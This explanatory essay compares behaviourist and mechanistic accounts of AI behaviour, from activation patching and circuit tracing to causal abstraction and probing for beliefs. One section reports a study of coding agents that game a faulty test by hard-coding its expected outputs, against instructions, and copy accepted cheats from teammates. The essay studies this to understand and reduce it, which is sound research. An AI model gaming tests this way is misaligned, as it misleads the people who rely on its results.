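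The comparison with reinforcement fits some kinds of training better than others. When developers reward a model for replies that people prefer, the model produces a response and the reward makes similar responses more likely. But a model first learns to predict existing text. At that stage, the algorithm raises the probability of whatever word comes next in the document, even if the model would have produced another, so there may be no response of the right kind to reinforce. The comparison between layers and covert behaviour is weaker still. For Skinner, covert behaviour is nearly always something the individual first did openly, whereas a model's intermediate activations were never outputs and seem closer to physiology.

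### Four questions about the same behaviour

*Machine behaviour* (Rahwan, Cebrian and colleagues, 2019) sets out a wider programme for studying machines from the outside that includes their mechanisms. It adapts four questions that the biologist Nikolaas Tinbergen asked about animals.

| Question | What it asks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanism | What triggers the behaviour, and what in the machine produces it? | A driverless car changes lanes because of its driving policy and what its sensors can detect |
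| Development | How did the machine acquire the behaviour? | A classifier's behaviour depends on which labelled images engineers chose for its training |
| Function | What does the behaviour do for people, so that it persists or spreads? | Developers take a successful trading strategy from one company to another |
| Evolution | Which earlier designs does it come from? | Early choices about microprocessors still influence computing |

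Rahwan and colleagues agree with Lanovaz that outside experiments are valuable. Companies often keep their code and training data secret, so outsiders may have only inputs and outputs to work with, and even someone with the code may be unable to predict what it will do. But Rahwan and colleagues expect questions about mechanism to require research into the insides of models. They compare the four questions to explanations of birdsong. What a bird learned and how its species evolved can each correctly explain why it sings as it does, but a full understanding needs both.

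A behaviourist can accept this division of labour, since explanations by consequences and history already cover most questions about development, function and evolution. The disagreement is over whether an explanation without the mechanism is incomplete as a causal explanation, or just leaves a separate question unanswered. On the interventionist account, an explanation by environment or training can be a good causal explanation if changing the environment or the training would change the behaviour.

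### How cheating spread between AI agents

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) shows how much researchers can learn this way. Its 17 experiments used AI agents, here language models that could read files, write code and run tests. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that correct code would fail. Vaid told the agents not to tailor code to particular test inputs, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. Vaid counted an agent as cheating if it passed the faulty test by tailoring its code to the test's inputs, for example by returning the wrong answer that the test required.

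Of the agents that worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of the code each teammate had submitted, marked "accepted" if it passed the visible tests and "rejected" if it didn't. In the first round, 33% of agents cheated, although the record was still empty. The cause was a statement in the team instructions that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When lone agents received that statement, 30 of 68 cheated. When Vaid removed it from the instructions for team agents with an empty record, only 4 of 68 cheated.

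In later experiments, Vaid put cheats into the record and changed one feature at a time. The percentages below are the shares of agents that cheated.

| Change | Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| One accepted cheat added to the record | gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% |
| One accepted cheat added to the record | gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% |
| "Accepted" labels removed | gpt-5.6-luna | 96% | 88% |
| Sentence about acceptance removed | gpt-5.6-luna | 96% | 81% |
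| Line added saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater | gpt-5.6-luna | 96% | 68% |
| Note added that the test was faulty | gpt-4.1 | 86% | 44% |
| Warning from an honest agent added to the team chat, with the cheat unlabelled | gpt-5.6-luna | 64% | 21% |

These changes come close to ideal interventions, since the problems, the rule and the weights stayed the same. Vaid ran most of the experiments on OpenAI's models through the company's API, which gave no access to their activations. In their written reasoning, the agents often gave the acceptance as a reason to copy the cheat. Vaid gives more weight to the experiments with labels, because written reasoning can leave out what caused the behaviour.

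The experiments also found a short-lived effect of history. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat on one problem then moved to a new problem with an empty record. When they continued in the same conversation, 70% cheated, compared with 32% of agents whose first record had also been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the previous agent's written notes, 39% cheated, compared with the same 32%. The weights never changed, so the earlier experience could affect behaviour only through the text that remained in the conversation.

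The evidence from large networks is less clear. Vaid placed one cheater in each of twelve networks of 256 agents, where every agent could see the code of six neighbours. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. But Vaid planted only the original cheater, and later exposure to cheating depended on what neighbouring agents had done, so this comparison resembles an observational study more than the experiments with labels do. On a second problem, none of 3,055 agents in the networks cheated.

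Vaid's experiments show that, for these models and this kind of task, a few words in the environment cause agents to cheat and other words reduce the cheating. They don't explain why the word "accepted" has this effect on a model. A behaviourist would expect the model's training history to explain it, and testing that would require retraining the model on different data.

### Identifying the stimulus

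Linguists and philosophers often credit Chomsky's (1959) *A Review of B. F. Skinner's Verbal Behavior* with ending behaviourism's dominance. Chomsky argues that laboratory terms such as "stimulus" lose their meaning when Skinner applies them to ordinary speech. If someone looks at a painting and says "Dutch", Skinner would attribute the remark to subtle properties of the painting. If the person had instead said that it was hanging too low or clashed with the wallpaper, Skinner would have had to attribute the remark to some other property. "We identify the stimulus when we hear the response", Chomsky writes, and he calls this a retreat to mentalistic psychology.

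This turns Skinner's charge of circularity against Skinner. The charge applies equally to anyone who says that a model refused the balloon question because of the question's "dangerous wording" but can identify such wording only by the refusals.

Experiments can avoid this problem if the researcher chooses the stimulus in advance. Vaid chose the word "accepted" before seeing which agents cheated, and also wrote down the design, the main outcome and a range of expected results for every hypothesis before running each experiment.

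The difficulty returns when a behaviourist tries to generalise. A label, a sentence in the instructions and a line about an audit share few words, yet each affected cheating in the direction its meaning would suggest. Behaviourists explain such cases by generalisation, the tendency to respond in similar ways to similar circumstances. But these texts are similar because they all concern whether cheating is acceptable. That similarity can make a difference only if the model processes the texts in some way, and how it does so is a question about its internal mechanisms.

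Defenders of mentalism, including some with behaviourist backgrounds, can build on this. In 1984 the psychologist Peter Killeen urged behaviour analysts to readmit mental terms. Much earlier, Edward Tolman had explained rats' behaviour by inner expectations, which he at first meant to define entirely by experimental measurements. By 1949, as Moore recounts, Tolman had decided that such terms helped only if they belonged to a model that led researchers to new relationships. A mental term that meets this condition does more than rename the behaviour.

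"The agent took cheating to be permitted" looks like an explanation of this kind. If it were true, we would expect the effects of the label, the sentence about acceptance and the audit. Vaid considers this explanation and tested it inside one small model, Llama-3.1-8B, with a probe trained to detect statements that cheating was allowed. On a scale where 0 is an agent working alone and 1 is an agent told that it may cheat, an accepted cheat scored 0.49 and the same cheat without labels scored 0.35. The result adds little to the behavioural evidence, because the 95% intervals overlap considerably and a probe can detect information that a model doesn't use.

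Permission can't be the whole explanation either, because 59 of 172 agents that saw a cheat in the record still cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected nearly every cheat. Vaid suggests that the record may also have supplied a method, since it showed agents code that passed a test that every correct solution failed. In another experiment, showing lone agents a working cheat as an anonymous piece of code raised the number that cheated from 4 of 60 to 12 of 60. A behaviourist can fairly point out that separating permission from method took experiments on the agents' surroundings, which someone content with the mental explanation might never have run.

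According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Chomsky also thought that children's learning of language had to depend on inborn mechanisms. Language models are evidence against the strongest version of this claim, because they acquire grammar from text without anyone building in its rules. However, they need far more text than a child ever hears, so while they show that this general kind of learning can produce fluent language, they do not show that children learn this way. Their success also does not refute another of Chomsky's points, that predicting the behaviour of a complex "organism (or machine)" should require knowledge of its internal structure as well as of what happens to it.

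### Machines that behave alike until something changes

Moore describes how the philosopher Jerry Fodor made this point with a vending machine. Someone puts in one coin too few for a drink and walks away. The next customer inserts a single coin and gets a drink. An unused machine of the same design would have kept the coin and done nothing. The coin is the same in both cases, so the difference must lie in the machines' internal states.

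Behaviourists answer that the earlier coin was also a public event, so an observer who had watched the vending machine all morning would have predicted the drink. Moore complains that critics think behaviourists explain each response by the stimulus just before it, when Skinner's explanations rely on a history of consequences.

Let h be a machine's history, s its present state, x its input and y its behaviour. Then s = g(h) and y = f(s, x). A behaviourist who knows how y depends on h and x can leave out s, since y = f(g(h), x). That dependence is easy to work out for a vending machine. For a language model, h includes an enormous body of text that outsiders usually can't see, and in practice the only way to find g(h) is to carry out the training. The state s is stored in a file, and anyone who copies the file gets a machine with the same behaviour and no training of its own. So once s is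 fixed, h makes no further difference to what the machine does, though it can still explain why the machine is in that state.

Vaid's results include a similar case. With no cheats in the record, gpt-4.1 cheated 9% of the time and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never did, so a tester who stopped there would have seen little difference between them. With one accepted cheat in the record, gpt-4.1 cheated 86% of the time, while Claude still never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Vaid thinks differences in alignment training (training meant to make a model follow rules and intentions) may be part of the reason. This is a behaviourist explanation, but nobody has tested it by retraining either model. It may not generalise to other settings, since Vaid also cites work by Hu and colleagues in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

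A change in the environment revealed the difference between the two models, as a behaviourist can point out, but Vaid had to think of that change first. Behavioural tests cover only the conditions that somebody has tried, which is one reason to want to know a machine's state as well as its record.

### When researchers can alter the inner state

In a 1987 passage that Moore quotes, Skinner accused cognitive scientists of guessing at inner processes without any suitable means of observing them. This was a reasonable complaint about psychology at the time, but researchers who study language models do have the means. Lanovaz concedes that engineers can inspect a machine's software and modify it directly, whereas a person's covert behaviour is out of an experimenter's reach. Lanovaz concludes that engineers and behaviour analysts should work together, with engineers changing the machine and behaviour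 analysts changing its surroundings.

Radical behaviourism has more room for this than its reputation suggests. Moore borrows from the psychologist G. E. Zuriff the observation that two statements are logically equivalent:

- Given a certain state of the organism, if certain environmental conditions hold, the response will occur.
- Given those environmental conditions, if the organism is in that state, the response will occur.

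An experimenter can hold either the environment or the training history fixed and change the other. Depriving a rat of food puts it into a state in which food will reinforce bar-pressing. Moore is willing to call this state a "material cause" of the behaviour, but rejects treating it as something mental that follows laws of its own.

Moore could therefore accept that adding a refusal direction to a model's activations causes refusals, while denying that anyone had found the model's caution. Moore says that changing an inner state is more valuable the more widely it works across different environments, and that changing the environment is more valuable the more widely it works across different inner states. Moore leaves it to experiments to decide which kind of change is more useful. For false refusals, that would mean editing the training data of some models and the activations of others,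 then comparing how well each change holds up on prompts not used to develop it.

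## Explaining behaviour by internal mechanisms

Mechanists think the inside of a network is the best place to look for the causes of its behaviour, mainly because experiments there are so well controlled. When Kim and Kim retrained a model on edited replies, they changed many weights at once without choosing any of them. A researcher who edits an activation changes only one or a few numbers and keeps the weights and the prompt fixed. The edit can affect the output only through the calculations that follow it, so it meets the conditions for an ideal intervention almost automatically.

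*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) compares interpretability researchers to a physicist who could see every atom and move it at will. They can measure a network exactly, repeat experiments perfectly, and intervene at any point in the calculation. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) notes that unobserved causes, the usual obstacle to causal inference, do not arise here because a network is a closed system that researchers control completely.

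Knowing the mechanism can also help predict how a system will behave on inputs that nobody has tried. Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, give the example of CLIP, a model trained to match images with text. CLIP classified an apple as a phone if it had a paper label reading "phone" stuck on it. Ordinary reliability tests had not revealed this. Researchers then found neurons inside the model that responded both to pictures of a thing and to its written name, which explained the mistake and made similar ones predictable. A behaviourist could have found the same fault by testing labelled fruit, but would have needed some reason to try it.

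Good access still doesn't guarantee a good explanation, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi themselves stress.

### Parts, activities and organisation

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg et al., 2025) uses a definition from the philosophy of science, in which a mechanism is a set of entities and activities organised to produce or maintain some phenomenon. A mechanistic explanation has to identify the parts and what each one does, and show how their arrangement produces the behaviour.

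Mechanisms can also contain other mechanisms. In an account of a brain circuit, a neuron's firing is a single activity, but it has its own mechanism, the opening and closing of ion channels. Williams and colleagues conclude that no single level is the truly mechanistic one, and they doubt that a network has a single correct division into parts. They think the best division depends on the researcher's goal, such as controlling outputs or predicting how the network will handle new cases.

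Kästner and Crook recommend studying trained networks as biologists study organisms, because training produces working parts that no programmer specified. In their account, researchers break a behaviour into smaller functions (decomposition), assign each function to a part of the system (localisation), and rebuild the system from what they have learned (recomposition).

Their main example is a circuit that detects curves in InceptionV1, an image classifier. Chris Olah and colleagues traced it through five layers and about 50,000 weights. Neurons near the input respond to edges at particular angles. Later neurons combine these into short lines, then into longer lines and rough curves, and finally into curves. The researchers used artificial images to test a rival explanation, that the last neurons responded only to certain curved objects. The neurons responded to curves of any colour, filled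 or not. One of the researchers then followed the description to set the weights of a new circuit by hand, and the new circuit responded to images much as the original did.

The rebuilt circuit is strong evidence for the description, because a wrong description would probably have produced a circuit that failed. It shows that the steps described are enough to detect curves. But to find out whether a network relies on a given part in a given run, researchers have to intervene on the network itself.

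### Copying an activation from one run to another

The usual intervention is activation patching. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe it as three runs of the same model:

1. In the clean run, the model processes "The Eiffel Tower is in", and the researcher saves its activations.
2. In the corrupted run, it processes "The Colosseum is in".
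3. In the patched run, it processes "The Colosseum is in" again, but the researcher overwrites one component's activation with the value saved from the clean run.

If the model now says "Paris", the component carries something that matters to the answer. To measure the effect, researchers often compare logits, the raw scores that a model gives to possible next tokens before it turns them into probabilities. Let D be the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome". Then

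recovery = (D patched − D corrupted) / (D clean − D corrupted).

Suppose D is 4 in the clean run and −2 in the corrupted run. If patching one attention head raises it to 1, the recovery is (1 + 2) / (4 + 2) = 0.5, so patching this head alone restores half the difference. If patching a head leaves D at −2, the recovery is 0. If it lowers D to −3, the recovery is about −0.17, which means the head's clean activation pushes towards the wrong city. Repeating this for every head shows where the two runs differ in ways that affect the answer.

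The components that activation patching finds depend on the choice of prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, note that patching from a sentence about the Louvre finds components that deal with the landmark, while patching from an Italian sentence about the Colosseum finds those that deal with the language. To study the balloon refusal, a researcher could pair "How do I blow up a balloon?" with "How do I fill up a balloon?" and compare the logits of "Sorry" and "Sure". This would find components that respond differently to "blow" and "fill", but miss any that contribute equally to both replies. The result would hold only for prompts like the ones tested.

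The results also depend on how the researcher corrupts the prompt. Meng and colleagues had earlier added random noise to the landmark's name instead of replacing it, and had concluded that recall of facts was concentrated in early and middle layers. Zhang and Nanda repeated the experiment on GPT-2 XL, a model from 2019. They found a clear peak around layer 16 when they added noise, but the peak was only a fifth to half as high when they substituted another name. They suspect that noise puts the model into states unlike any that occur in normal use, and so disrupts the mechanism the experiment was meant to measure.

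Patching can run in either direction, and the two directions can give different results. Suppose an output depends on two components, A and B.

| The output needs | Copy A's clean value into the corrupted run | Copy A's corrupted value into the clean run |
|---|---|---|
| Both A and B | No change, because B is still corrupted | The behaviour breaks |
| Either A or B | The behaviour returns | No change, because B still works |

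Heimersheim and Nanda describe patching in one direction as testing whether a component is sufficient to restore the behaviour, and patching in the other as testing whether it is necessary to maintain it. A researcher who patches one component at a time in only one direction can therefore overlook a real cause.

### The indirect object circuit

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) used this kind of experiment to give an unusually full account of one small piece of behaviour in GPT-2 small, a model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary", the indirect object. Across 100,000 such sentences, it gave the correct name a higher score than the other name 99.3% of the time.

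Wang and colleagues started at the output and worked backwards. They used path patching, which changes a head's effect on one chosen later component and leaves its other effects alone. They found 26 heads of seven kinds, and the main ones carry out three steps:

1. At the second "John", duplicate token heads detect that the name has already appeared and pass on the position of its first appearance.
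2. At the end of the sentence, inhibition heads use this information to reduce the attention that later heads give to "John".
3. Name mover heads attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output.

This explanation covers what each group of heads does as well as where it is, and Wang and colleagues tested some of these functions separately. To find out whether name movers copy names in general, they calculated what these heads would output if they attended entirely to a given name. That name was among the top five candidates more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

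They then removed every head outside the circuit by replacing its output with its average over similar sentences that contained three unrelated names. The circuit alone kept 87% of the model's margin between the right name and the wrong one. But when they removed all the name movers from the full model, the margin fell by only 5%, because other heads, which normally did something else, took over the copying. Someone who saw only this experiment might conclude that the name movers hardly mattered.

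In a stricter test, Wang and colleagues removed the same heads from the circuit and the full model and checked whether the two still behaved alike. They found that the two did when the heads were chosen at random or formed a whole class. But a search for the worst case found sets of heads whose removal made the two margins differ by 3.09, compared with the full model's ordinary margin of 3.56. The circuit was therefore incomplete, in ways that Wang and colleagues could not explain.

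The account did predict a mistake. If the model identifies the wrong name by its repetition, repeating the right name too should make it choose wrongly more often. Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the last one, and the model preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the inserted sentence was about John, the figure was 0.4%. They admit that someone could have thought of these sentences without knowing the circuit. Still, they could work out from the mechanism which change to the prompt was worth trying, and they could not have done so from a record of the model's correct answers.

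### Tracing a circuit through a replacement model

Attention heads are large components, and one head can perform many unrelated functions. Each layer also has a block of neurons, called a multilayer perceptron (MLP), that processes each token position separately. Wang and colleagues did not analyse these blocks. Single neurons are hard to interpret because most respond to several unrelated things. A common explanation is that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many neurons.

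In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) build a replacement model that is easier to read than the original. They train a large set of artificial units, called features, to reproduce the outputs of the original model's MLPs, with a penalty that keeps most features inactive at any moment. The replacement model uses these features in place of the MLPs. Many of the features respond to something a person can name, such as Texas or words that rhyme with "it". For one 18-layer test model, the replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's in half of a set of moderately difficult cases.

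To study a particular prompt, the researchers add a correction for whatever the features don't reproduce, and take the attention patterns from the original run as given. They can then calculate how much each feature contributes to each later one. A feature with activation 2 and a connection of weight 0.5 to a later feature adds 1 to that feature's input. These contributions form an attribution graph, a diagram running from the words of the prompt through the features to the output. Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections, so a program removes the least important ones.

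The correction guarantees that the replacement model gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt, so the match is not evidence that the two work in the same way. Ameisen and colleagues therefore treat a graph as a source of hypotheses, which they test by changing the corresponding activations in the original model.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight Anthropic model. Asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Haiku answers "Austin". The graph showed features for Dallas leading to features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to favour "Austin". It also showed a more direct route from Dallas to the answer. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated California features taken from a prompt about Oakland, Haiku answered "Sacramento", as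 it should if its answer depends on an intermediate step that represents the state.

In their best-known result, they gave Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued with a line ending in "a starving rabbit". The graph showed features for "rabbit" and "habit" active at the line break, before Haiku had produced any of the second line. This suggests that Haiku had begun looking for a rhyme before writing the line, even though it produces one word at a time.

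Lindsey and colleagues then suppressed both features and activated one for "green" that they had found in another poem. The edit changed the word at the end of the line, but only when they made it at the line break. Suppressing "rabbit" alone also changed the words leading up to the rhyme, so that they suited "habit". When the researchers activated "rabbit" or "green" in a random sample of 25 poems, Haiku ended the line with that word in 70% of cases.

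These interventions are good evidence that something present at the line break affects both the last word and the words before it. They are weaker evidence that Haiku always writes verse this way, since the researchers found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they examined. The researchers could not tell whether Haiku had no plan in the other poems or had one that the features failed to capture.

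Later work has found the same thing in some models but not in most. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports circuits in other language models that parallel the ones in Haiku. Ma and Rui, in *Where's the Plan?*, tested the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families at more than ten sizes. In all three, a probe could read the coming rhyme from activations at the line break, and more easily in larger models. But patching showed that only Gemma-3-27B depended on that information.

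*(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?* proposes a strict definition, under which a model plans only if one representation causes both a later word and the earlier words that prepare for it. For example, a feature for "accountant" should cause both the noun and the "an" before it. Some models passed this simple test. When writing couplets, models often identified a rhyme early, but even large ones seldom planned far ahead. Haiku's "rabbit" feature seems to meet both parts of the definition, since it affected the words leading up to the rhyme as well as the rhyme itself.

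Many experiments of this kind are open to doubt because activating a feature can push it far beyond its usual range, whereas patching copies in a value that the model produced on another prompt. In another experiment, Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. When they replaced the features for opposites with features for synonyms, Haiku gave a synonym in each language, which suggests that the three languages share a mechanism. But the researchers had to set the synonym features at six times their normal strength, and a change that large may do more than swap one operation for the other.

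### Swapping an intermediate sum

A network can reach the right answer by an unexpected method. Lindsey and colleagues found that Haiku adds 36 and 59 along two routes at once. One estimates that the sum is near 92, the other determines that numbers ending in 6 and 9 add up to a number ending in 5, and together they give 95. Someone who adds the units and carries the one would also get 95, so we can't tell from the answer which method produced it.

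Researchers can use causal abstraction to test directly whether a network uses a proposed algorithm. As Millière and Buckner explain, any algorithm can be written as a causal model whose variables represent its intermediate results. The researcher pairs each variable with a set of activations in the network. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if changing a variable in the algorithm always has the same effect on the output as making the matching change to the paired activations.

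Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a network that adds three numbers, x, y and z. Suppose it first calculates S = x + y, stores the result at some location L, and then adds z. On the input (1, 2, 3), this algorithm gives 6. If S is replaced with its value from a second input, (4, 5, 6), the algorithm gives 9 + 3 = 12. To test whether the network works this way, a researcher runs it on (1, 2, 3) but replaces the activations at L with those from its run on (4, 5, 6). If L stores x + y, the network should also answer 12, which isn't the correct sum for either input.

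One such swap is not enough. The table shows what the network would output if L held other things, first for the second input that Geiger and colleagues use and then for (2, 5, 9).

| What L holds | Answer with L taken from (4, 5, 6) | Answer with L taken from (2, 5, 9) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing that affects the answer | 6 | 6 |
| x only | 9 | 7 |
| x + y | 12 | 10 |
| x + z | 12 | 13 |
| y + z | 12 | 15 |
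| x + y + z | 15 | 16 |

An answer of 12 in the first test fits three hypotheses equally well, and the second test separates them. Geiger and colleagues therefore require the algorithm and the network to agree on every pair of inputs, and they apply the same test to the location that is supposed to store z. If L passes, a probe may still detect traces of z in it, but those traces do not help produce the answer.

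Real networks rarely pass perfectly, so researchers report the proportion of swaps in which the network and the algorithm agree, called interchange intervention accuracy. In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) ran the addition experiment on a copy of GPT-2 small that they had trained to add three numbers from 1 to 10 without error. They searched for the combination of activations that best behaves like x + y, because they did not expect to find it stored in particular neurons. The search is itself a form of training, which is one reason to ask whether its result is unique.

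Up to layer 4, the network kept the three numbers x, y and z separate. By layer 11, only their complete sum remained. In the layers between, the hypothesis that the network had already added x and y fit better than the equivalent hypotheses for the other two pairs, but it was only partly accurate. Pîslar and colleagues think x + y fit best because the network processes tokens in order, so when it reaches y, x is available but z is not. They found no layer at which the network switched completely from one step to the next.

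The hypothesis that the network adds all three numbers at once was perfectly accurate at every layer because it specifies no intermediate steps. A perfect score therefore means little unless the hypothesis is substantial. Pîslar and colleagues instead let the explanation vary with the input. In their combined model, the network adds x and y for some inputs and takes a different partial step for others, while the rest are left unexplained. The model becomes less accurate as it covers more inputs.

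The method can also show that two networks differ in more than their scores. Geiger and colleagues trained two networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using sentences with complicated combinations of "every", "some" and "not". BERT, an earlier kind of language model, got 88% right, and a simpler network got 46%. Using swaps, they found that BERT partly followed the step-by-step logic they had used to label the sentences, while the simpler network showed no sign of it. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) applies causal abstraction to Llama and concludes that the model uses ordinary base-10 addition even for cyclic concepts such as the months of the year.

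### Why finding the place is not enough

Most patching experiments test something much simpler than an algorithm. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) shows that checking whether a component carries the effect of an input amounts to testing a three-variable model, in which the input affects the component and the component affects the output. A positive result shows that the component matters on the prompts tested, but not what it does.

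In *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*, Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024) object that many studies stop at this point and call the result a mechanism. A study may find a neuron that affects the behaviour without specifying how the neuron works, or map a circuit without dividing it into steps. By the philosophers' definition, this identifies some of the entities but leaves out their activities and organisation.

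Vilas and colleagues' main example is the recall of facts. Researchers had located facts in the middle layers of a GPT model, but Hase and colleagues found that this location was a poor guide to which layers to edit to change the facts. Vilas and colleagues suggest that researchers had misjudged what the layers do because nobody had spelled out, step by step, how the model produces a fact.

Neuroscience has had the same problem. Researchers long knew which brain circuits are involved in processing speech, but according to Vilas and colleagues, they understood what each part contributes only after working out what steps the task requires. Vilas and colleagues recommend explaining a behaviour at several levels at once: what the system is doing and why, what algorithm it uses, and how its parts carry out the algorithm's basic operations. Findings at one level then limit what is plausible at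 the others.

The objection seems right about patching used alone, and it applies to the refusal direction found by Joad and colleagues. Adding that direction makes a model refuse more often, but this doesn't show how the words "blow up a balloon" produce the direction, or what later layers do with it. The objection applies less to the indirect object circuit, which Vilas and colleagues themselves cite as a good example of dividing a circuit into steps.

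Williams and colleagues would fill the gap partly with more research on behaviour. They argue that a mechanism is always a mechanism for some behaviour, so a vague description of the behaviour leaves it unclear what the parts are supposed to explain. For this reason they consider it misleading to describe the study of mechanisms as the opposite of the study of behaviour, as many people do. One survey, for example, compares the move to studying models' internals to psychology's move from behaviourism to neuroscience. Behavioural experiments can also rule out algorithms before anyone looks inside a model. For this purpose, Williams and colleagues recommend looking for odd cases, patterns of failure and other signs that distinguish one algorithm from another, and consider scores on standard tests less useful.

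Vaid's experiments on agents that cheat separated the effect of being told that cheating was acceptable from the effect of seeing a working cheat. A mechanist who knew only that agents copy each other might look for a single circuit and miss that there were two influences to explain. The mechanist could use the behavioural results to choose which pairs of prompts to use for patching. Mechanists can concede this point about method to behaviourists and still hold that a complete explanation must include the internal mechanisms.

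### How far these explanations reach

The indirect object circuit explains the choice between two names in sentences built from 15 templates, in a model far smaller than those in use today. Circuit tracing extended such accounts to a commercial model with a much wider range of behaviour, but the accounts were less complete. In March 2025, Lindsey and colleagues reported that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they had tried. They chose their published examples from these successes, and believe even those examples capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

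Circuit tracing leaves out, among other things, how the model forms its attention patterns. It takes these patterns from the original run, so it can show what information moved from one word to another but not why the model moved it. In the indirect object circuit, it would therefore take as given the result of the central step, in which the inhibition heads turn the name movers' attention away from "John".

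Other groups have since adopted the method, largely on small models that anyone can download. Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen list versions for Gemma-2-2B, Qwen3-4B and a Llama model with about a billion weights. Using open models lets outsiders check and extend the work, but it does not show that the method works as well on the largest models.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, still lists incompleteness and scaling among the open problems. It says that developers continue to build more powerful systems without fully understanding how they work, and that it is unclear whether current mechanistic methods are sufficient for the serious failures that behavioural tests miss. Mechanists can therefore explain the causes of selected behaviours well, and in a few cases describe the steps involved, but they cannot yet explain any given behaviour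 of a large model on request.

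## Describing internal states as beliefs, desires and intentions

Mechanists describe what they find as heads, features and directions, while people usually explain an action by what someone believed or wanted. *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior* (Jacovi, Bastings and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical self-driving car that crashes into a wall. Debris on the camera made the software read a 20 km/h sign as 50 km/h, so the car was going too fast when it hit a bump it could not detect. People readily divide such a story into how the software represented the world (the limit is 50), what caused that representation (the sign and the debris), and what affected the outcome in some other way (the bump). Each part helps answer a different what-if question. With a clean camera, the software would have represented the limit correctly. Without the bump, it would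 still have got the limit wrong, but the car would not have crashed.

If an explanation leaves out one of these parts, people tend to fill it in by imagining what they would have done. Jacovi and colleagues cite evidence that even students of AI attribute humanlike mental powers to AI systems. A mental description can therefore seem natural and still be wrong, so researchers need a way to check it against the mechanism.

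### From concepts to propositions

*Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) proposes translating a system's mechanisms into propositional attitudes, which are attitudes towards a proposition. For example, someone can believe that it is hot outside, want this to be true, suppose it for the sake of argument, or give it a probability of 0.5.

Finding the concepts active in a model is not enough to identify its beliefs, desires or intentions. If features for "kill" and "humans" are both active, the model might be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Finding the proposition isn't enough either, since a system that represents an earthquake might believe that one has happened or have one as a goal.

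Chalmers's long-term aim is "thought logging", in which a program would take a record of a system's computations and list the system's attitudes as they change. For a chess program, the log might contain the goal of winning, a judgement with probability 0.8 that moving the queen to f8 will win, the goal of making that move, and then the move. This is much like the trace that GPS printed, but programmers wrote the goals into GPS, whereas someone logging a neural network's thoughts would have to infer its goals from its activations.

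Describing an internal state as a belief, desire or intention requires a theory of what makes it represent one thing and not another. According to Chalmers, most such theories rely on one or both of two principles. Under the information principle, a state represents what it reliably correlates with, and under the use principle, what it represents depends on the processing and behaviour it produces. Probes provide evidence about what a state correlates with, and interventions provide evidence about how it affects processing and behaviour.

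The two kinds of evidence can fall short in different ways. Researchers edited one layer of a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome, but only some of the model's outputs then fit a belief that the tower was there. The model advised people to fly to Rome to see it, but did not complete "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower".

Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, argue that language models have internal representations by the standards of several competing theories. They consider five conditions:

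- The internal states carry information about the world.
- They help to cause the system's behaviour.
- They take part in something like ordinary reasoning.
- Their structure mirrors the structure of what they represent.
- A selection process, such as evolution, gave them this role.

For the fourth condition, they cite an experiment in which researchers gave GPT-3 the names of reddish colours with their numerical codes. It could then work out the codes for blues, which suggests that it had already learned from text how colours relate to one another. For the fifth, they argue that training selects weights that reduce error, much as evolution selects useful traits.

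Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that the evidence for internal representations is strong, but that whether models have beliefs and desires is still an open question. A system could represent a great deal and still be too disorganised in its behaviour to count as believing or wanting anything.

### The Othello board

The best-known evidence for such representations comes from a language model trained on Othello, a game played with black and white tiles on a board of 64 squares. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained the model, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves such as "F5 D6 C3", without giving it the rules or showing it a board, and it learned to produce legal moves. They then trained probes to read from its activations whether each square was black, white or empty, and the probes were wrong 1.7% of the time.

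A probe that had learned the rules during its own training could have worked out the position from activations that stored only the moves, as Goldstein and Levinstein note. Li and colleagues therefore edited the activations. When they changed the pattern for a black tile on a square to the pattern for a white one, the model predicted moves that suited the altered board, even if no legal game could reach that position.

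Memorised games are unlikely to explain the model's performance. Every game of Othello begins with one of four moves, and the researchers chose one of these moves and left every game that began with it out of the training data. The model did as well on those games as on the others.

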